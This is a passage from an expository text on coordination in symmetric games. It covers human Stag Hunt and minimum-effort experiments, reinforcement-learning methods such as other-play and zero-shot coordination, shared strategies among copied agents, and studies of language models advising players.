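The first row also includes 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. Choices of stag fell fastest where mistakes reduced payoffs most, as one would expect if people learn more quickly when the difference in payoffs is larger. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance can explain the variation, because each criterion selects the same equilibrium in all three games.

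Dal Bó and colleagues combined these data with seven other experiments, for a total of 970 people and 18 treatments. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 treatments and stag in two. In those two, 96% and 100% of people chose stag in round 8. Where hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 90%, although the 90% came from a single session with ten people.

Three of the experiments used payoffs equivalent to the example Stag Hunt, where a hunter needs to be 75% sure that the other will choose stag. On average, 60% of people chose stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth, but sessions varied widely. By round 8, everyone chose stag in at least one session and nobody did in at least one other. In a game like this, what a group happens to do early on can matter as much as the payoffs.

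The size of stag's basin of attraction, as Dal Bó and colleagues call it, predicts choices better than either criterion. It is the highest probability of hare at which stag is still a best response, which is 1/4 in the example Stag Hunt. Risk dominance depends only on whether this number is above or below 1/2. In the data, the share of people choosing stag rises as the basin grows, and the relationship becomes stronger with experience.

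Most of the earlier games had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range, in which each person played sixteen Stag Hunts at once in every round. People again chose stag more often when the basin was larger, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose stag. For basins of intermediate size, people chose stag less often than in the earlier experiments, where participants played one game at a time. Behaviour may therefore depend on the setting as well as on the payoffs. Paying people in lottery tickets, which is meant to make them risk-neutral, had no clear effect, so differences in attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results.

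### Minimum-effort games in pairs and large groups

The minimum-effort game extends the Stag Hunt to more actions and more people. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. Each person received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same level is an equilibrium. Each person earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1, but someone who chooses 7 when another person chooses 1 earns 10 cents.

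In the first round, 31% of people chose 7 and 2% chose 1. The lowest effort soon fell to 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round 72% of people chose 1, so the groups had coordinated fairly well on the worst equilibrium.

Pairs did much better than large groups, which is a reason not to apply the large-group result to bimatrix games. Most pairs who stayed together reached level 7, while people who changed partners after each round did not settle on any one level.

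The payoffs explain part of the difference between large groups and pairs. Raising one's effort by one unit costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents only if everyone else chooses at least the higher level, so it is worthwhile if the probability of that is at least 1/2. In a pair, the one partner must therefore choose at least that level with a probability of at least 1/2. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently and are equally likely to do so, the probability for each of them must be at least about 0.95.

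Honda notes that these payoffs make the two-player game a borderline case, because all its equilibria have the same potential. Risk considerations therefore favour neither high nor low effort, and something else must explain why fixed pairs did well. Repetition is a plausible reason, since a player who chooses 7 for a round or two at a small loss can show a partner that it is safe to follow. The combined Stag Hunt data fit this explanation. Among treatments in which stag's basin was 1/5, people chose stag more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more times.

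## Symmetric games as models of learning and copied agents

In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring high rewards. Such agents can settle on a poor equilibrium, as large groups of people did in the minimum-effort game. They can also learn to coordinate with one partner and then fail with another. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning often study these problems in small matrix games before turning to larger tasks. Common-payoff games represent teams, zero-sum games represent contests, and games like the Prisoner's Dilemma represent social dilemmas, where what is best for each agent is bad for the group.

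### Independent learners

An early study of learning in common-payoff games is Claus and Boutilier (1998), *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. The simplest agents in it are independent learners, which take no account of the other agent. An independent learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each of its own actions a pays. After taking action a and receiving a reward r, it changes the estimate to

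Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)),

where λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, for example, a reward of 10 moves an estimate from 0 to 1. The agent chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and its choices become less random over time.

In a pure coordination game where a match pays 10, each agent's estimates of the value of its two actions would approach 5 if the agents kept choosing at random. But once their choices start to follow their estimates, a few chance matches on one action make both agents more likely to repeat it, and this shared history breaks the symmetry. Claus and Boutilier found that independent learners soon coordinated, reaching each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials.

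Learning can go wrong when a mismatch is costly. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, both agents have the matrix

A = [10 0 k; 0 2 0; k 0 10],

where k is zero or negative. Both choosing the first action or both choosing the third pays 10. Both choosing the second pays only 2, but it is also an equilibrium. Early in training, each agent chooses almost at random, so the other's first action pays (10 + 0 + k)/3 on average and its second pays 2/3. If k is −100, these averages are −30 and about 0.67. Both agents therefore turn to the second action, which then pays even better because the other agent chooses it more often. They are almost certain to end up with 2 each instead of 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, the first action is better than the second only if k is above −8.

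Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observe each other's actions, estimate the payoff of every cell in the matrix, and track how often the other agent has chosen each action. These agents did only slightly better in the pure coordination game, and the penalty k had a similar effect on them. Even an agent that knows a match on the first action has a payoff of 10 will avoid that action if it expects the other agent to keep choosing at random. Claus and Boutilier proposed more optimistic ways of exploring to make the better equilibria more likely.

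### Self-play and unfamiliar partners

In self-play, a program controls both players during training and improves both strategies together. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker. These are zero-sum games, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so a strategy learned against one opponent is still good against another.

In common-payoff games, agents that trained together may fail with other partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Self-play teaches some pairs to swerve left and others to swerve right. Both conventions work perfectly in training, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet. Slowing down would be safer with an unfamiliar partner,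 but self-play gives the robots no reason to learn it.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked how designers could avoid this. In their version of the problem, several designers agree on a learning method but train their agents separately. The agents then meet with no chance to adapt to one another, hence the name "zero-shot coordination". The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

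### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent to do well with a partner that may have different names for the actions. Let J(x, y) be the common payoff when the players use strategies x and y, and let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Other-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximises

the average of J(x, φ(y)) over all φ in Φ,

where φ(y) is the strategy y after the relabelling φ. Self-play maximises J(x, y) alone.

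Suppose two players each pull one of three levers and win only if they pull the same one. A match on lever 1 or lever 2 gives a payoff of 1, and a match on lever 3 gives 0.9. Two relabellings of the levers preserve the payoffs: one changes nothing and the other swaps levers 1 and 2.

| Strategy of both players | Payoff with no change | Payoff with levers 1 and 2 exchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
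| Always lever 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lever 1 or 2 at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always lever 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Agents trained by self-play learn to pull lever 1 or lever 2. Agents trained by other-play choose lever 3, for the same reason that players in the colour game should choose red. Hu and colleagues tested a version with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9. Self-play agents earned 1 with the partners they had trained with but failed to coordinate with separately trained ones. Other-play agents earned 0.9 with either kind of partner.

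They also applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give limited hints about colour and rank. Swapping the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so the colours were randomly relabelled for each agent separately during training. The highest possible score is 25. In the auxiliary task listed in the following table, agents learn to predict whether their own cards are safe to play or discard.

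| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Basic method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Basic method with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play and barely reduced performance in self-play. But the auxiliary task alone helped even more, so conventions about colour names were not the only obstacle. Relabelling the colours also leaves some conventions unchanged. For example, one agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. A partner who doesn't know this convention will misunderstand the hint.

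Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In comparisons using the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15, worse in three and the same in two. This was a small test in a single game, but it suggests that avoiding arbitrary conventions also helps with human partners.

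### Ambiguity that other-play leaves

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best method designers could agree on if their agents had no common labels. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this is not always true, because several incompatible strategies may maximise the other-play average. In their example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds, with a payoff of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. After a first-round match, the players can both repeat their actions or both switch. Bhaskar found the same ambiguity in repeated coordination.

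Their expected total is 1/2 if they follow the same rule and −1/2 if they follow different ones. Other-play cannot choose between the rules because each gives 1/2 when both players follow it. In experiments, Treutlein and colleagues found that separate training runs learned different rules. They suggest that the same problem may explain why Hu and colleagues saw a gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi when they added other-play to the basic method.

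The designers could agree on a way to break ties. Treutlein and colleagues trained several agents by other-play, scored their behaviour with a randomly generated function that all the designers shared, and kept the agent with the highest score. They proved that a suitable function solves the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it. But agreeing on an arbitrary function is much like agreeing on a lever, which the problem was meant to rule out. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that designers should share only high-level ideas and not code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

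Irrelevant differences can also affect the result. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in a third round. Under other-play, this difference determines which player should change levers after a first-round mismatch, although the extra task has nothing to do with matching. A designer who overlooked this would probably have both players randomise again.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much implementation details matter in other-play. They trained agents for Yokai, a newer alternative to Hanabi as a test of coordination, and varied details such as the network design and learning schedule to produce 22 implementations. They discarded 11 whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. The remaining agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones,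 a difference that was not significant. This is encouraging for other-play, but one team chose all the variations and tested them on a single game. Independent teams might interpret the method in ways that differ more.

### Copies that share a strategy

A company can run many copies of one program, and researchers often train a single neural network to control every member of a team. Copies use the same strategy but can act differently if they randomise separately or receive different information. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when such a team improves its shared strategy in small steps.

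A shared strategy is locally optimal if no small change, made by all the copies together, raises the common payoff. Emmons and colleagues proved that every locally optimal shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no copy can raise the payoff by changing its strategy alone, even by a large amount.

For two players, the proof is short. Let A = Aᵀ be the common payoff matrix, and let both players use x. Suppose x is not an equilibrium, so that one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action i, which means (Ax)_i > xᵀAx. Now let both players independently switch to i with a small probability ε and otherwise follow x. The payoff becomes

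(1 − ε)² xᵀAx + 2ε(1 − ε)(Ax)_i + ε² a_ii.

In the middle term, exactly one player switches, which raises the expected payoff. In the last term, both switch, which may lower it greatly. But when ε is small, ε² is tiny compared with 2ε(1 − ε), so the expected payoff rises overall, which means the original strategy x was not locally optimal.

This agrees with the earlier description of symmetric equilibria as stationary points of xᵀAx. Emmons and colleagues' theorem also covers larger teams and teams in which only some members are interchangeable. If the members' payoffs differ from the common payoff by at most ε, no member can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone.

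In one example, two self-driving taxis each choose whether to serve a group of people who want to go home or a group who want to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same one, so A = [1 2; 2 1]. The best shared strategy is to choose each group with probability 1/2, for an expected payoff of 1.5. This is an equilibrium, because a taxi whose partner chooses at random expects 1.5 whatever it does. But the taxis could get 2 if one always served the first group and the other always served the second.

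Not every symmetric equilibrium is locally optimal. If each group needs two taxis, the matrix becomes [1 0; 0 1], a pure coordination game. Choosing a group at random is still an equilibrium, but it is now the worst shared strategy, and the payoff rises if both taxis shift slightly toward the same group.

### When copies change in different directions

A team at a locally optimal shared strategy may still gain if its members change their strategies in different ways. In the first taxi game, suppose one taxi raises its probability of serving the first group to 0.6 and the other lowers its probability to 0.4. They now choose different groups with probability 0.52, so the expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. If both had moved to 0.6, the expected payoff would have fallen to 1.48.

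The same thing happens in other two-player games. Let d be a small shift of probability between actions that x already uses. All these actions pay the same against x, so

When both players shift in the same direction, (x + d)ᵀA(x + d) = xᵀAx + dᵀAd, and when they shift in opposite directions, (x + d)ᵀA(x − d) = xᵀAx − dᵀAd.

If a shared shift lowers the payoff, opposite shifts raise it by the same amount. Emmons and colleagues generalised this to any number of players, proving that, except in certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared strategy withstands small joint changes exactly when it involves no randomising.

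To see how often teams would randomise, they generated common-payoff games with two to five players and two to five actions, and searched each for the best shared strategy. When payoffs were random, the best strategy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. In coordination games, where the highest payoff always came from everyone choosing the same action, the best strategy they found was always stable.

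With two players and two actions, the best shared strategy is mixed only if choosing different actions gives a higher payoff than matching on either action. If the three payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, this happens with probability 1/3.

Instability matters in practice if owners can modify their individual copies. An owner who adjusts one taxi alone cannot raise the team's payoff. Two owners who adjust their taxis at the same time may raise it if the adjustments go in opposite directions, or lower it if they go in the same direction.

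### When imposing symmetry helps

Requiring agents to share a strategy makes the search much smaller. With ten agents and three actions, there are 59,049 possible outcomes, but only 66 if all that matters is how many agents choose each action. A shared neural network can also learn from every agent's experience. Tewolde and colleagues show that when a game has enough known symmetries, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium that respects them. In five-action versions of rock-paper-scissors, for example, rotating the actions leaves the game unchanged, so a strategy that respects this symmetry must choose all five with equal probability.

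The restriction can also lower the payoff, by an amount that depends on the game. These examples from Emmons and colleagues all have common payoffs:

| Problem | Best payoff with a shared strategy | Best payoff with separate strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Two taxis, each group needs one | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two taxis, each group needs both | 1 | 1 |
| Two robots, one resource | about 5.04 | 5.25 |
| Ten robots, three actions | 1 | slightly more than 1 |

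In the third problem, each robot privately learns whether its need for the resource is high or low, with equal probability. The resource is worth 6 to the team if a robot with high need gets it and 4 if a robot with low need does. Each robot can be cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random; if only one is aggressive, it gets the resource; and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared strategy is for a robot with low need to be cautious and for one with high need to be aggressive with probability 1/6. This gives an expected payoff of about 5.04 (not 4.28, as Emmons and colleagues print). If one robot is always cautious and the other is aggressive only when its need is high, the expected payoff is 5.25. The shared strategy does almost as well because the robots can respond to different information.

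In the last problem, each of the ten robots gets 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more if one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Copies that randomised between b and c to get the higher payoff would succeed at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

Giving agents different strategies helps only if something determines which agent uses which one. If a designer can assign roles before the agents start, as a company can with its fleet of taxis, there is little reason to make them share a strategy. Finding the highest payoff in a two-player common-payoff matrix is also easy, whereas finding a symmetric equilibrium is CLS-complete. Tewolde and colleagues therefore recommend learning about a game before imposing symmetry on its players. They note that some forms of self-play impose symmetry implicitly.

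If the agents come from different designers or cannot tell their roles apart, they may be unable to use separate strategies, like the drivers in Chicken. Tewolde and colleagues add that an agent that forgets its past is in much the same position as several copies of one agent. For example, a dispatcher who sends out two taxis but cannot remember the first choice when making the second faces the same problem as two taxis running the same program.

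All of this assumes that copies randomise independently. Two taxis with the same program and the same random seed would always choose the same group, so the payoff would be 1 instead of 1.5.

### Language models in repeated games

Large language models usually read a description of a matrix game and choose an action, sometimes with a record of earlier rounds, whereas the agents above learn the game over thousands of rounds of training. In 2025 Elif Akata and colleagues reported experiments in which language models played repeated two-action games against one another, simple strategies and people. The models did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent can protect its own interests by defecting, but poorly in Battle of the Sexes, where the players do best by taking turns. GPT-4 coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's choice before making its own. The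 tested models are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

Models from different companies can also give opposite advice about the same game. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast for advice 100 times each on two one-shot games for groups of four. One was a weakest-link game, a form of minimum-effort game, in which each player chooses an effort g from 0 to 20 and earns

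20 − g + 1.6 × (the lowest effort in the group).

If everyone chooses 20, each player earns 32, and if everyone chooses 0, each earns 20. A player who chooses 20 when someone else chooses 0 earns nothing. ChatGPT recommended 0 in 81 of 100 runs and 20 in 11, while Gemini recommended 20 in 95.

Two players who followed different models would therefore usually fail to coordinate, even though each model's usual advice corresponds to an equilibrium. ChatGPT also recommended no effort in 53% of runs when asked how to respond to each possible minimum effort by the others. This is a mistake because a player who knows the others' minimum does best by matching it. Gemini recommended matching every time.

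The other was a public goods game, a social dilemma in which each of four players has 20 tokens and every token contributed pays 0.4 to each player. A player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4, but the group as a whole gets 1.6. ChatGPT recommended contributing nothing in 95 runs. Gemini recommended contributing nothing in 43 runs and everything in 54.

### When other people may use AI

Atella-Suri and Kube also tested whether people behave differently when others may consult AI. In April 2026 they ran both games online with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. About half of them read in the instructions that the same rule applied to everyone in their group, while the rest read that some group members might use AI.

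| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (of 20) | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Average effort (of 20) | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Effort expected from others | 11.38 | 9.41 |
| Share who raised effort with the others' minimum | 85% | 86% |

Contributions were about 22% lower and effort about 18% lower when others might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube give the differences as 29% and 21% because they divide by the lower figures. They had predicted the fall in contributions but expected effort to rise, because they thought AI would help people recognise the best equilibrium.

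The effort results fit the logic of the Stag Hunt. Raising effort by one unit subtracts 1 from a player's payoff and adds 1.6 if everyone else chooses at least that much, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that they do is at least 5/8. People responded to others' effort in much the same way in both conditions, but they expected less effort from others when AI might be involved. In a coordination game, lower expectations are enough to reduce effort even if payoffs don't change.

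The evidence is not strong, since the p-values for the two main results were 0.042 and 0.031 and one result contradicted the prediction. The instructions also introduced inequality along with AI, because they told some participants that others might not face the same restriction. Participants felt less close to group members who might use AI, and resentment of the unequal rule may partly explain this.

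Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, Dvorak and colleagues found that people coordinated less when they were told that AI would make the other side's decision, but not when they were unsure whether it would. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that the behaviour of group members matters more for cooperation than whether one of them is an AI. People who can observe what others do may rely less on their expectations about AI than people who play once.

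### Where the one-shot matrix falls short

The minimum-effort experiments showed that coordination can be much harder for a large group than for a pair, so a two-player matrix can make coordination look too easy. A group whose members get AI advice from different sources could fail to coordinate even if most pairs within it would succeed.

Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn about their partners, and their actions may carry information. In Hanabi, a hint conveys more than its literal content if both players share a convention. A matrix of complete plans can represent such a game in principle, but it can hide useful structure.

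In the game with two levers and two rounds, for example, repeating an action after a match is different from switching in the original sequence of moves. In the matrix of complete plans, however, exchanging "repeat" and "switch" for both players leaves every payoff unchanged. Players who had to respect this extra symmetry would randomise after a match, and their expected total would be 0 instead of 1/2. Treutlein and colleagues therefore define relabellings on the sequence of actions and observations, and warn that applying symmetry to the matrix allows too little coordination.

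The payoffs may be unknown as well. Claus and Boutilier's agents have to learn the payoff matrix while the other agent's behaviour is changing. Emmons and colleagues mention assistance games, in which a robot has the same payoff as a person by definition but must learn what the person wants. Such a game satisfies A = B from the start, but the robot may choose badly because it does not know A.
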